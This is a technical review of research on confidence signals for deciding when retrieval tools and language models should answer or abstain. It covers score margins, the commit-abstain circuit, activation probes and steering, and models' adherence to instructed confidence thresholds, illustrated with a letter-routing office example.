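Jiang and colleagues tested the margin on Exomiser, a tool that clinicians use to find the genetic cause of a disease. They ran it with patients' recorded findings but no genetic data, and it ranked the right gene first for 13.3% of 939 patients with very rare diseases. Accepting its answers only for the tenth of patients with the widest margins raised this to 29.0% (95% interval 17.7% to 42.7%), so about seven in ten accepted answers were still wrong. A perfect confidence measure would have accepted only right answers, because the tool was right for more than a tenth of all patients.

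The system could not use the top score to select a tenth of the patients, because 228 tied for the highest value. Its accuracy would have been between 0.0% and 4.3%, depending on which of them it accepted. Even with these 228 excluded, accuracy among the other 711 patients was 28.5 percentage points higher in the tenth with the widest margins than in the tenth with the highest top scores.

The researchers' own disease-ranking software was 81.0% accurate on the tenth of cases with the widest margins between the top two diseases, but only 45.8% accurate on the tenth with the highest top scores. The number and rarity of a patient's recorded findings explained 92% of the variation in the top score. Subtracting the 10th-ranked disease's score from the top score, instead of the runner-up's, gave 74.1% accuracy, and subtracting the median score gave 47.1%. All three subtractions cancel b, so canceling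 b can't fully explain the margin's higher accuracy. Unlike the other two differences, the margin also measures how far the top disease is ahead of its closest rival.

Margins still tended to be wider for patients with more recorded findings. None of the 217 patients with only one or two findings was in the accepted tenth, compared with 24.6% of patients with more than fifteen. Yet the software was right for 19.4% of the patients with one or two findings, not much below the 24.0% for those with eight to eleven. A trigger based on the margin would send every patient with so few findings to a doctor.

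The 81.0% may also be too high, because the same person compiled most of the patient records and many of the disease profiles. Under the strictest control for this overlap, overall accuracy fell to 5.2%. Accuracy in the tenth accepted by margin fell to 12.3%, still more than double the overall figure.

### Removing the right options

The right diagnosis was always on the list in the rare-disease data, so those tests could not measure presence. Jiang and colleagues therefore used two other tasks and deleted entries at random, leaving some queries with no right option. In the first task, SciFact, the model ColBERTv2 matched 300 scientific claims with 5,183 abstracts. The second was the medical-term matching from their temperature tests, which they scored separately with SapBERT and BM25. SapBERT, the same language model as before, measures similarity on a fixed scale. BM25 is a formula that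 adds up points for matching words and gives more points for rare ones.

The table gives the AUROCs after a quarter of the entries were deleted, which left about a quarter of the claims and terms without a right option. The correctness columns cover only the cases that still had a right option.

| Task and scorer | Correctness, top score | Correctness, margin | Presence, top score | Presence, margin |
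|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, ColBERTv2 | 0.753 | 0.833 | 0.717 | 0.680 |
| Medical terms, SapBERT | 0.869 | 0.831 | 0.841 | 0.787 |
| Medical terms, BM25 | 0.760 | 0.808 | 0.657 | 0.721 |

On SciFact, the margin predicted correctness better than the top score did but predicted presence worse, as the decomposition suggests. The margin was also worse for presence with SapBERT, and the difference was larger on a second collection of medical terms. With a tenth of that collection's entries deleted, SapBERT's top score had an AUROC of 0.902 for presence, compared with 0.684 for the margin. Random deletion puts the margin at some disadvantage, because it can remove the runner-up while leaving the right entry in place.

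With BM25, the top score did not beat the margin for presence, although the researchers had predicted that it would with both scorers. BM25's top score depends heavily on how many rare words the medical term contains, which obscures how well the vocabulary fits the term. Subtracting the total weight of the term's own words, which involves no comparison with other options, raised the top score's AUROC to 0.767 for presence and 0.850 for correctness, both higher than the margin's. The office could similarly correct a letter's top score for the letter's length.

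The office may therefore need more than one trigger. It could defer a letter when the margin is small, because the choice is unsettled, or when the corrected top score is low, because no department seems to fit. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found a similar split in language models. Their output confidence separated right from wrong answers but was poor at detecting unanswerable questions.

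When a model answers in free text, the right option may be missing from the answers it samples. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, had models reword each question five times and answer each version ten times. Across three models and six sets of questions, the 50 samples included the right answer for 21% to 100% of questions. An estimate of how much probability lay in answers not yet sampled predicted poorly whether the right one was missing, with an AUROC of 0.550. Variation among answers to the same rewording reached 0.696, and a trained detector reached 0.780. In a separate comparison, the samples included a right answer for 61.1% of questions with an 8-billion-parameter model and only 66.0% with a 32-billion-parameter model.

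### Two situations with the same scores

As noted earlier, the scores alone are not enough to tell whether the margin will outperform the top score. Jiang and colleagues prove this using two independent random numbers, U and V, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The leader's score is U and the runner-up's is U − V, so the margin is V.

In the first situation, the leading option is right exactly when V is above 0.5, so the margin separates right from wrong perfectly, while the top score, which is unrelated to V, does no better than chance. In the second, the leading option is right exactly when U is above 0.5, so the top score is the perfect measure and the margin does no better than chance. U and V have the same distribution in both situations, so any statistic computed from the scores alone also has the same value in both and can't show whether switching to the margin would help or hurt.

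The proof applies only to methods that use unlabeled scores alone. It does not rule out methods that also use cases with known answers, the text of the query, or knowledge of how the scorer works, such as the role of rare words in BM25.

LIRICAL, another diagnostic tool, shows how much the form of the scores can matter. It reports the same ranking of diseases both as likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly the findings support each disease, and as probabilities. The margin's AUROC was 0.056 higher than the top score's with likelihood ratios, but 0.281 lower with probabilities. The leading disease's probability was at the top of its range for 79.8% of patients, and the gap to the runner-up was numerically zero for 28.0%.

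## The margin between answering and abstaining

A margin between departments cannot show that no department handles a letter. But a chat model can decline to answer, and it also assigns scores to the words it would use to decline. The answer-abstain margin is the score for the best answer minus the score for abstaining. Suppose a clerk asks a chat model what date a letter proposes for a meeting, and the letter proposes none. The model should reply that it can't tell, so a useful margin would be low or negative.

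Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this margin, which they call the commit-abstain margin. They divide the vocabulary into two sets. The abstaining set has 17 tokens that open replies such as "Unfortunately, I don't have enough" and "Unclear from the given context". The answering set has every other token. Software takes the logits at the end of the prompt, before the model produces a word:

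answer-abstain margin = highest logit in the answering set − highest logit in the abstaining set

For the clerk's question, the three highest logits might be 14.2 for "March", 14.1 for "April" and 13.0 for "Unfortunately". The answer-abstain margin is 14.2 − 13.0 = 1.2, so the model starts to name a date. The top-two margin is only 0.1, because it compares the two months.

When the margin is positive, the highest-scoring token in the vocabulary is an answering token. The models in this study always wrote their highest-scoring token, so the sign of the margin determined how the reply began. Nguyen and colleagues compared the sign with full replies of up to 256 tokens, and the two matched in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions began as answers and became abstentions partway through.

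To build the list of abstaining tokens, the researchers ran the models on 1,000 separate unanswerable questions and collected the first tokens of replies that declined to answer. Two annotators judged each token together with the ten that followed. The list leaves out "The", which can start both "The answer is" and "The passage does not say", but it includes "I", which can start "I think" as well as "I don't know". Three other lists, with between 8 and 36 tokens, gave similar results. All the lists contain English words that begin a free-form reply, so an office whose model replies in Portuguese, or starts every reply with a case number, would need a new list or have to compute the margin at a later token.

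### Splitting the margin into contributions

In each layer, two kinds of components add their output to the residual stream. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer processes each position separately. The ten models in the study have about 300 to 1,600 components each.

A token's logit is the product of its weight vector u and the final residual vector, plus a constant. The gap between two logits therefore depends on the difference between two weight vectors:

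d = u(best answering token) − u(best abstaining token)

The final residual vector is a sum of component outputs c1, c2 and so on, so the margin is a sum too:

margin = constant + d · c1 + d · c2 + …

Each product is one component's contribution. A positive contribution pushes the margin toward answering and a negative one pushes it toward abstaining. With invented numbers and only five components, the clerk's question might look like this:

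| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Constant | +0.3 |
| Attention head, layer 5 | +1.1 |
| MLP, layer 9 | +2.4 |
| Attention head, layer 14 | +0.6 |
| MLP, layer 20 | −1.9 |
| Attention head, layer 22 | −1.3 |
| Margin | +1.2 |

The contributions add up exactly, but they do not precisely predict the effect of removing a component. The network rescales the residual vector before it computes the logits, and the calculation holds that scale fixed. Later components also take the output of earlier ones as input, so removing the MLP in layer 9 would change the contributions of layers 14, 20 and 22.

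### Ten models and three sets of questions

Nguyen and colleagues tested models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families: Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi. They drew 1,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, from each of three collections. KUQ has questions that nobody knows the answer to, such as unsolved research problems. SQuAD 2.0 has questions about a passage that may not contain the answer. MuSiQue has questions that require several documents, and the unanswerable versions lack one of those documents.

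Across the 30 combinations of model and collection, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811 and a range of 0.640 to 0.913. But a system that deferred to a human whenever the margin was below zero would miss 27% of the unanswerable questions and defer about 29% of the answerable ones. The share of unanswerable questions missed ranged from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

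The model's first word changes at a margin of zero, but zero is not necessarily the best threshold for deferral. On MuSiQue, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's margins ranked the questions well (AUROC 0.875), but they were below zero for 74% of the answerable questions and above zero for only 1.6% of the unanswerable ones. A lower threshold would have let the model answer many more questions.

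Nguyen and colleagues call an answer to an unanswerable question "unsupported commitment" and describe it as a failure of control rather than knowledge. They reason that the margin is a function of the residual vector, so if the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance, the vector must contain information about answerability. This is true of the questions as a whole, but it does not show that the activations distinguished any particular one of the 27% from an answerable question.

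### Finding the components that matter

To find out which components affect the margin, the researchers adapted a method called causal head gating. They first picked 72 to 87 candidates per model whose contributions differed most between answerable and unanswerable questions. Each candidate got a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They then set the gates in three steps:

1. Adjust all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
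2. Continue from there while adding pressure to open every gate.
3. Go back to the result of step 1 and continue while adding pressure to close every gate.

Gates on unimportant components follow the pressure. Nguyen and colleagues call a component abstention-promoting if its gate stays mostly closed in step 2, and commitment-promoting if its gate stays mostly open in step 3. They kept the components that got the same label in at least eight of ten runs and named this group the commit-abstain circuit.

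The circuits were small, with 16 to 64 components, or 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's total (median 5.2%). About a quarter of the components in the circuits were MLPs. The sum of the circuit's contributions and the constant had the same sign as the full margin in 88.4% of cases. Starting with so few candidates limits a circuit's size, but when the researchers started with four times as many in three of the models, the circuits gained only one to three components.

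A component's label depends on whether its signed contribution to the margin is higher on answerable or unanswerable questions, so the label may not match the direction in which the component pushes. In an example from the paper, a component adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It always pushes toward answering, but it counts as abstention-promoting because closing its gate lowers the margin most where the model should abstain. By the same rule, a component that adds nothing on answerable questions and subtracts 2.0 on unanswerable ones would count as commitment-promoting, although it only pushes toward abstaining.

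### An early push and a late correction

The signed contributions are more informative than the labels. Nguyen and colleagues added them up layer by layer for unanswerable questions. The running total rose through the first 80% of the layers whether or not the model went on to abstain. It then fell sharply if the model abstained. If the model answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then fell too little to bring the margin below zero. The invented sum above has the same pattern, with +4.1 from the first three components and −3.2 from the last two.

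The researchers also changed the components' outputs to test whether they cause the decision. Multiplying them by three had these average effects:

| Change | Answerable questions with an abstention | Unanswerable questions with an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Commitment-promoting components tripled | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-promoting components tripled | 41.5% | 19.7% |

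Each change reduced one kind of error and increased the other, much as moving a threshold would. Multiplying the commitment-promoting components by 1,000 almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions, but when the abstention-promoting components were multiplied by the same factor, the model still answered about 26% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the correction comes late and is too weak to guarantee abstention.

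This is weak evidence about normal operation, because a thousandfold output outweighs everything else in the residual stream. The scoring may also favor answering. Nguyen and colleagues scored these tests by the sign of the margin instead of the written reply, and the answering set contains all but 17 tokens in the vocabulary. If the software reselects the leading tokens after each change, a model that has started producing nonsense will usually count as answering.

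When the researchers switched off the commitment-promoting components, 31.7% of all questions flipped from abstaining to answering and 3.4% flipped the other way. We would expect the opposite if these components mainly pushed toward answering, so some of them may lower the margin on unanswerable questions. The AUROC fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.069 when the researchers removed the same number of random components.

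Without the abstention-promoting components, 17.1% of questions flipped to answering and 7.8% to abstaining, while the AUROC fell by only 0.03. Two models account for more than half of that 17.1%, and in four of the ten models more questions flipped to abstaining than to answering. The tests therefore support the claim that the circuit separates answerable from unanswerable questions. They give less support to the claim that one group of components pushes toward answering and another corrects it.

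### What a single sum leaves out

Suppose the clerk asks about a second letter, which does propose a date. The early components contribute +1.1, the late ones −0.2 and the constant +0.3. The margin is 1.2, the same as for the letter without a date, but for that letter the late components contributed −3.2. The margins alone don't show this difference.

A question from SQuAD 2.0 shows a similar loss in a real model. In the passage, many of Labour's key figures did not return to the Scottish Parliament after an election, and the question asks whose key figures did return. The 3-billion-parameter Ministral model answered with a margin of +1.37. The 20 largest contributions from its circuit added up to −5.22, but the rest of the model more than canceled them out.

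Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on the circuit's separate contributions, plus a few summary figures such as their mean and maximum. Its output is the probability that a question is answerable. They trained it on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, with these average results:

| Measure | Margin with a threshold of zero | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Right choice between answering and abstaining | 69.2% | 81.4% |
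| AUROC | 0.782 | 0.864 |
| Answerable questions with an abstention | 32.0% | 12.7% |
| Unanswerable questions with an answer | 30% | 25% |

The classifier made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the raw margin, mostly because it abstained less on answerable questions. It was only a little better at abstaining on unanswerable ones, and on MuSiQue it was worse. It cut abstentions on answerable MuSiQue questions from 47% to 19%, but it also raised the share of unanswerable questions answered from 12% to 26%. On MuSiQue, an office mainly worried about invented answers would have been better off with the raw margin, unless it set a stricter threshold for the classifier.

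The thresholds also make the comparison somewhat unfair. The researchers chose the classifier's threshold using questions with known labels but left the margin's threshold at zero, which was a poor choice for some models. This probably accounts for part of the 12.2 points, but not for the improvement in AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

Logistic regression, a simpler classifier, made the right choice 10.6 points more often than the margin did. Like the margin, it adds up its inputs, but it learns a weight for each one. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from giving every contribution the same weight, rather than from adding them up. The choice of components also matters. The same kind of neural network, trained on equally many components from outside the circuit, had a mean AUROC of 0.757, slightly below the raw margin's. HaMI, an existing detector that uses whole activation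 vectors, reached 0.838, so the circuit's advantage over other trained detectors is modest.

The gains were 21.6 points on KUQ, 8.0 on SQuAD 2.0 and 7.0 on MuSiQue. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) give a reason to discount the KUQ gain. The answerable questions in KUQ come from collections of factual questions, while the unanswerable ones come from a separate source. A simple classifier using only the words of each question could tell the two groups apart with an AUROC of 0.94. The network trained on the circuit may have learned the same difference in style.

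Nguyen and colleagues also tested their classifiers on two collections that they had not used in training. They included two larger models, with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters, for which they located new circuits and trained new classifiers on the original three collections. On HotpotQA, where misleading passages replace the ones that hold the answer, the choice to answer or abstain was correct 91.6% of the time on average with the classifiers, compared with 87.0% with the raw margin. On SelfAware, which has questions without a definitive answer, the average rose from 67.0% to 76.1%. The classifier beat the margin for all 12 models on both collections.

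SelfAware is a weak test of transfer, however. Kamiński and colleagues found that it has the same flaw as KUQ, and that a classifier trained on the wording of either collection reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91 on the other. The smaller gain on HotpotQA is probably better evidence of transfer.

### Internal signals that do not reach the reply

Several other groups have found that a model's activations can indicate that a question is unanswerable even when the model answers it. Kamiński and colleagues used versions of MuSiQue in which each question appears once with the necessary documents and once without. A classifier based on wording did no better than chance on these pairs. Across six models, probes trained on activations beat it by at least 44 points of AUROC on datasets of this kind, so the signal cannot come only from style.

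Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found a similar gap in models that reason at length before they answer. They gave five such models mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The models did so for only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems, although by the end of the reasoning, probes distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems with an accuracy above 80% for most of the models. A method that monitored the activations and intervened in the reasoning raised correct abstentions to between 61% and 78% and lowered accuracy on answerable problems by at most 2.5 points. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports the same gap in models that answer questions about images.

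A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so it matters whether changing the signal changes the reply. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) tested this in two models in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. They subtracted the average activations for answerable questions from those for unanswerable ones to get a direction in activation space. They chose among candidate directions using the log-odds of the first token of "unanswerable" against all other tokens combined, a measure closely related to the answer-abstain margin.

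Adding the chosen direction to the activations raised the abstention rate to 96.8% on unanswerable questions, but also to 95.2% on answerable ones. Subtracting it lowered the rates to 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively. The direction clearly affects whether a model abstains, but applying the same change to every question does not help the model abstain on the right ones. That would require applying the change selectively.

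Wagner tried selective intervention on questions from an online forum, some of which rested on a false premise. Under an ordinary prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model challenged none of 120 false premises. When told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound questions. When Wagner gave that instruction only for the 35% of questions that a probe rated most suspect, the model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. Probes reached an AUROC of about 0.7 on these more natural questions, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware, where the wording alone was enough to reach 0.87.

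Even a real internal signal may add little to a good prompt. Kamiński and colleagues compared three ways of running four models on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models answered correctly or abstained properly 37% of the time. A probe trained on other datasets raised this to 56%, and a one-line instruction to abstain when necessary raised it to 62%. The probe did worse than the instruction largely because its thresholds did not suit the new questions.

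### Rival accounts of the mechanism

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives a different account from that of Nguyen and colleagues. It reports directions in the activations that indicate whether a model recognizes a person, film or other entity. Steering along these directions could make a chat model refuse questions about familiar entities or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. On this account, the model refuses by default and recognition suppresses the refusal, whereas Nguyen and colleagues describe a score for answering that builds up first and is corrected by later components. The two accounts may describe different situations, since an unfamiliar athlete's name poses a different problem from a missing document or an unsolved research question.

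Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested how far the start of a reply controls the rest. When Kazei forced a model with 1.7 billion parameters to begin with the opening words of a refusal, only about a third of the replies became real refusals, and the rest went back to answering. This is consistent with the 97.6% agreement that Nguyen and colleagues found, because their models generated their own first words. A first token can therefore predict a reply well without controlling it, and tests that change a model's components should score the whole reply.

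Kazei's results also make it unclear what triggers a refusal. All 147 of this model's refusals concerned events after its training data ended, and nearly all questions about such events named a year. The model refused none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier facts, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong.

### Wrong answers to answerable questions

Nguyen and colleagues did not cover those obscure questions. They checked only whether a question could be answered, not whether the model's answer was right. If the clerk's letter proposes a meeting in March and the model replies "May", the decision to answer still counts as correct because the question was answerable. The 81.4% in their results therefore doesn't measure how often the model's answers were right.

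Signals of answerability may not help much with such errors. Wagner trained a probe to separate questions the model answered correctly from unanswerable ones, leaving out questions the model answered wrongly. When Wagner applied the probe to the omitted questions, it grouped them with the correctly answered ones. *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* (2025) offers one possible reason. A model may produce false statements through shortcuts or spurious associations learned from the same training objective as its true statements, so its internal computations may look alike for both.

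The evidence for an internal signal of correctness differs between models. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Kazei's probes predicted right answers at most about three percentage points better than a classifier that used only features of the question. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the advantage was 21 to 25 points on two collections of factual questions. Some models therefore carry a usable signal, but the answer-abstain margin was not designed to capture it. In the clerk's first example, the margin over abstaining was 1.2, but "March" led "April" by only 0.1, which an office that checked only the margin over abstaining would miss.

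## Whether models act on their own confidence

An office could let a model decide which letters to refer to a person, with the instruction to refer any it is unsure about. This would work only if the model defers when its confidence is low, and if its confidence is low when its answer is wrong. A model could meet the first condition and fail the second if it reliably acts on a confidence signal that predicts errors poorly.

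Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested four language models on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a difficult collection of factual questions. They turned each question into a multiple-choice question with one right option and three wrong ones. The experiment had four phases:

1. The model picks one of the four options and cannot abstain.
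2. The same questions return with a fifth option, which is to abstain.
3. The researchers change one model's activations while it answers the Phase 2 prompt.
4. The prompt tells the model to abstain if its confidence is below a stated percentage.

The researchers measured confidence in two ways in Phase 1, so the option to abstain could not influence it. Calibrated confidence is the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on 1,000 other questions. The temperatures ranged from 4.1 for GPT-4o to 29.3 for DeepSeek 671B, so the raw probabilities were far too high. For verbalized confidence, the researchers used a separate prompt to show the model its own answer and ask it to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

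### Confidence and an implicit threshold

Kumaran and colleagues describe abstention as a process with two stages. First the model forms a confidence C in its answer, then it compares C with a threshold T:

probability of abstaining = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((C − T) ÷ τ))

At C = T, the model is equally likely to answer and to abstain, and τ determines how gradually it shifts from abstaining to answering as C rises past T. The researchers gave the models no threshold in Phase 2 and instead inferred T and τ from each model's choices. For GPT-4o, T was about 77% and τ about 20 percentage points. By this formula, GPT-4o would abstain on 34% of questions where its confidence was 90%, and on 79% of those where it was 50%. The researchers present the two stages as a description of behavior and do not claim that the network computes them in sequence.

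When allowed to abstain, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Abstaining at random at the same rate would have left accuracy at about 63.7%. Perfect abstention at that rate would have raised it to 100%, because GPT-4o answered only 43.4% of the questions and could get 63.7% right. If its preferred answers stayed the same between phases, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined.

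The other models also gained accuracy by abstaining, in amounts that varied with how much they abstained:

| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Abstained | Accuracy on answered questions | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |

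The accuracies on answered questions are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures than these calculations for Gemma (60.5%) and Qwen (73.1%). The researchers also tested a Llama model but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

Calibrated confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions with an effect roughly ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its subject and wording, or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. The control for subject and wording was weak because it kept only 23% of the variation in the questions' embeddings. But every question came from the same collection and had a right answer among its options, so the difference in style that weakened the tests on KUQ cannot explain this result.

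The implicit thresholds are rough figures. The 77% for GPT-4o comes from a formula that also includes other features of the question. The published coefficients for a formula with confidence alone put the threshold at 56%. The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model abstains. The Phase 2 prompt warned that some questions might have no right option and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry." A follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), asked GPT-4o whether to give a user an answer it had already chosen. The model abstained 72% of the time with a similar warning and 35% without it. An office that rewrote its prompt could therefore unintentionally change how many letters reach the clerk.

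### Steering Gemma's activations

Phase 2 shows that low confidence and abstention go together, which could happen if something else causes both. To test for a causal link, the researchers used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, as Lavi and colleagues did in their work on unanswerable questions. It requires access to a model's activations, so Kumaran and colleagues applied it only to Gemma 3 27B, in these steps:

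1. For each Phase 2 question that Gemma answered correctly, compute the answer-abstain margin, using calibrated probabilities instead of logits.
2. Pick 25 questions with wide margins and 25 with narrow ones. In the wide group, the best answer had an average probability of 0.64 and abstaining had 0.12. In the narrow group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27.
3. Subtract the narrow group's mean activations from the wide group's to get a "high-confidence" direction, and scale it to 3% of the usual length of the residual vector.
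4. Add or subtract up to twice this vector at one layer, at the last token of the prompt, on 500 other questions.

Using only correct answers in step 1 kept the direction from simply separating right answers from wrong ones.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest push toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Between these two extremes, coverage rose from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

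These figures also show that the signal controlled how often Gemma abstained but was poor at choosing which cases to abstain on. Gemma answered 19.8% of all questions correctly at the low setting (0.335 × 0.592) and 49.9% at the high setting (0.93 × 0.537). The high setting added answers to 59.5% of the questions and correct answers to 30.1%, so about 51% of the added answers were right. If the office used the low setting, its clerk would receive two-thirds of the cases, and Gemma would have handled about half of those correctly. The error rate on the remaining third would be 41%, compared with 46% at the high setting.

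### What the steering test can establish

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of claims: those about what goes together, what an intervention changes, and what would have happened in a particular case. In the paper's example, changing a model's activations makes it refuse. Researchers can conclude from this that intervening at that place affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that they have found the mechanism of refusal or that the same change will work on new kinds of prompts.

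By that standard, Phase 3 shows that pushing Gemma's activations along this direction changes how often it abstains on this prompt. It is less clear whether the direction represents confidence. The two groups of questions differed in the probability of abstaining as well as in the probability of the best answer, and the activations came from a prompt that offered the option to abstain. The vector could therefore represent a tendency to choose option 5 for any reason. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) builds a vector to represent abstention and adds or subtracts it in the same way. A confidence vector and an abstention vector could both change the abstention rate, so that change alone doesn't show which one Phase 3 used.

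A steering vector that works is also only one of many that would. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, infinitely many vectors have the same effect, because later layers ignore some directions in the residual stream and adding one of these to a steering vector doesn't change the output. In two models, adding random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector made little difference to traits such as politeness and formality. Small samples add to the uncertainty. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors built from 5 to 30 randomly chosen examples vary widely. Kumaran and colleagues used 25 examples on each side, though they chose them from the extremes.

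They also report no test with random vectors of the same length, which would be needed to show how special this direction is. General disruption is still an unlikely explanation, because adding and subtracting the vector had opposite effects, and damage to the computation should have pushed abstention the same way both times. The swing of nearly 60 points from such a small change also suggests that the direction matters.

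### Splitting the effect into parts

Kumaran and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through measured intermediate steps. They considered two:

- Redistributed confidence is the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining.
- A policy shift is a change in how likely the model is to abstain at a given level of confidence.

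They attribute 67.1% of the effect of steering to redistributed confidence and 26.2% to the policy shift. The first figure rose to 71.0% when they accounted for question difficulty. They conclude that steering works mainly on the first stage of their model, in which confidence forms.

A direct effect equal to another 39% of the total remained after both steps, so the percentages add up to about 132%. The researchers attribute this to the nonlinear formula for abstention.

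A more serious difficulty is that the first step is almost the same as the outcome. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so the sign of its answer-abstain margin determined whether it abstained. Before steering, the probabilities averaged 0.25 for abstaining and 0.37 for the best answer, a margin of 0.12. On a question with that margin, Gemma would still answer if steering lowered the margin by 0.10, but would abstain if steering lowered it by 0.15. Any intervention that changes the choice has to move this margin past zero, including one that only raises the logit of the digit 5.

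The 67.1% could therefore reflect a loss of confidence in the answer, a direct push toward abstaining, or both. The analysis assumes that steering changes confidence, which then changes the decision, but the researchers read confidence and the decision from the same five probabilities at the same moment. A stronger test would measure confidence where the option to abstain cannot affect it, for example by steering the model on the Phase 1 prompt and checking whether the four options' probabilities move closer together.

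### Telling a model which threshold to use

In Phase 4, the prompt instructed the model to estimate privately how likely its answer was to be right. The model was to answer if the estimate was above a stated threshold, and otherwise reply "5" to ask a better-informed model for advice. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. Because the model could ask for advice, Phase 4 tested deferral as well as abstention.

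All four models deferred more often as the threshold rose, but most did not apply it as stated. The researchers calculated the threshold at which a model with a given confidence would be equally likely to answer and to defer:

even-odds threshold = shift + scale × confidence

For a model that followed the instruction exactly, the shift would be 0 and the scale 1, so the even-odds threshold would equal the model's confidence. The fitted values were quite different:

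| Model | Scale | Shift | Even-odds threshold at 60% confidence | Even-odds threshold at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 10% | 46% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 37% | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 55% | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 41% | 54% |

GPT-4o would defer more often than not if it were 80% confident and told to answer above 50%. At 60% confidence, it would defer half the time even if told to answer above 10%. DeepSeek comes closest to following the instructed threshold on average, but its choices change very gradually around it. At 80% confidence and a threshold of 50%, it would still defer about a third of the time.

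The scale is relative to the researchers' measure of confidence, which may differ from the private estimate that the prompt asked for. A scale of 0.66 could mean that Gemma gives its own confidence too little weight, as the researchers suggest. It could also mean that calibrated confidence is a noisy measure of whatever Gemma uses, since noise in a predictor generally shrinks its estimated effect.

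With the original prompt, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's results therefore show that an instructed threshold can work, but that an office could write a clear instruction and still get almost no deferrals.

Even for GPT-4o, a stricter instruction raised accuracy only slightly, by about 1.1 points on the answered questions for each 10-point increase in the threshold.

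Putting a threshold in the prompt also changes the confidence scores that software might read. When the researchers used confidence measured in Phase 4, it correlated with abstention at −0.91, while the threshold correlated with abstention at 0.11. With Phase 1 confidence, the correlations were −0.69 and 0.63. The Phase 4 scores already reflected the threshold, so if the office puts a threshold in the prompt and then applies a second one to the resulting probabilities, it counts the same caution twice.

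Kumaran and colleagues infer from the predictive power of Phase 1 confidence that instructions act on the second stage and leave the first largely unchanged. This is weak evidence, because they measured that confidence in a separate run without instructions. In about 18% of GPT-4o's Phase 4 trials, the leading answer differed from the one it had chosen in Phase 1, so the first stage changes at least partly.

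### Two measures of confidence

Calibrated and verbalized confidence were only partly correlated (0.32 to 0.43 across the four models). Together they predicted abstention better than either did alone, whether or not the models were instructed to use a threshold. A single score read from the output therefore misses part of what determines whether a model abstains.

A signal that predicts when a model abstains does not necessarily predict when it is wrong. In Gemma, verbalized confidence predicted free abstention better than calibrated confidence did, but it was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53, compared with 0.63 for calibrated confidence).

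The researchers also trained probes on Gemma's activations at the last token before its answer. The probes predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, no better than calibrated confidence at 0.62. But the activations predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.75, even after the researchers accounted for both kinds of confidence, the top-two margin and the rest of the distribution over the four options. The researchers do not know what extra information the activations contain. It does not seem to be hidden information about errors, because the part of the correctness probe's output that neither kind of confidence explained predicted abstention no better than chance.

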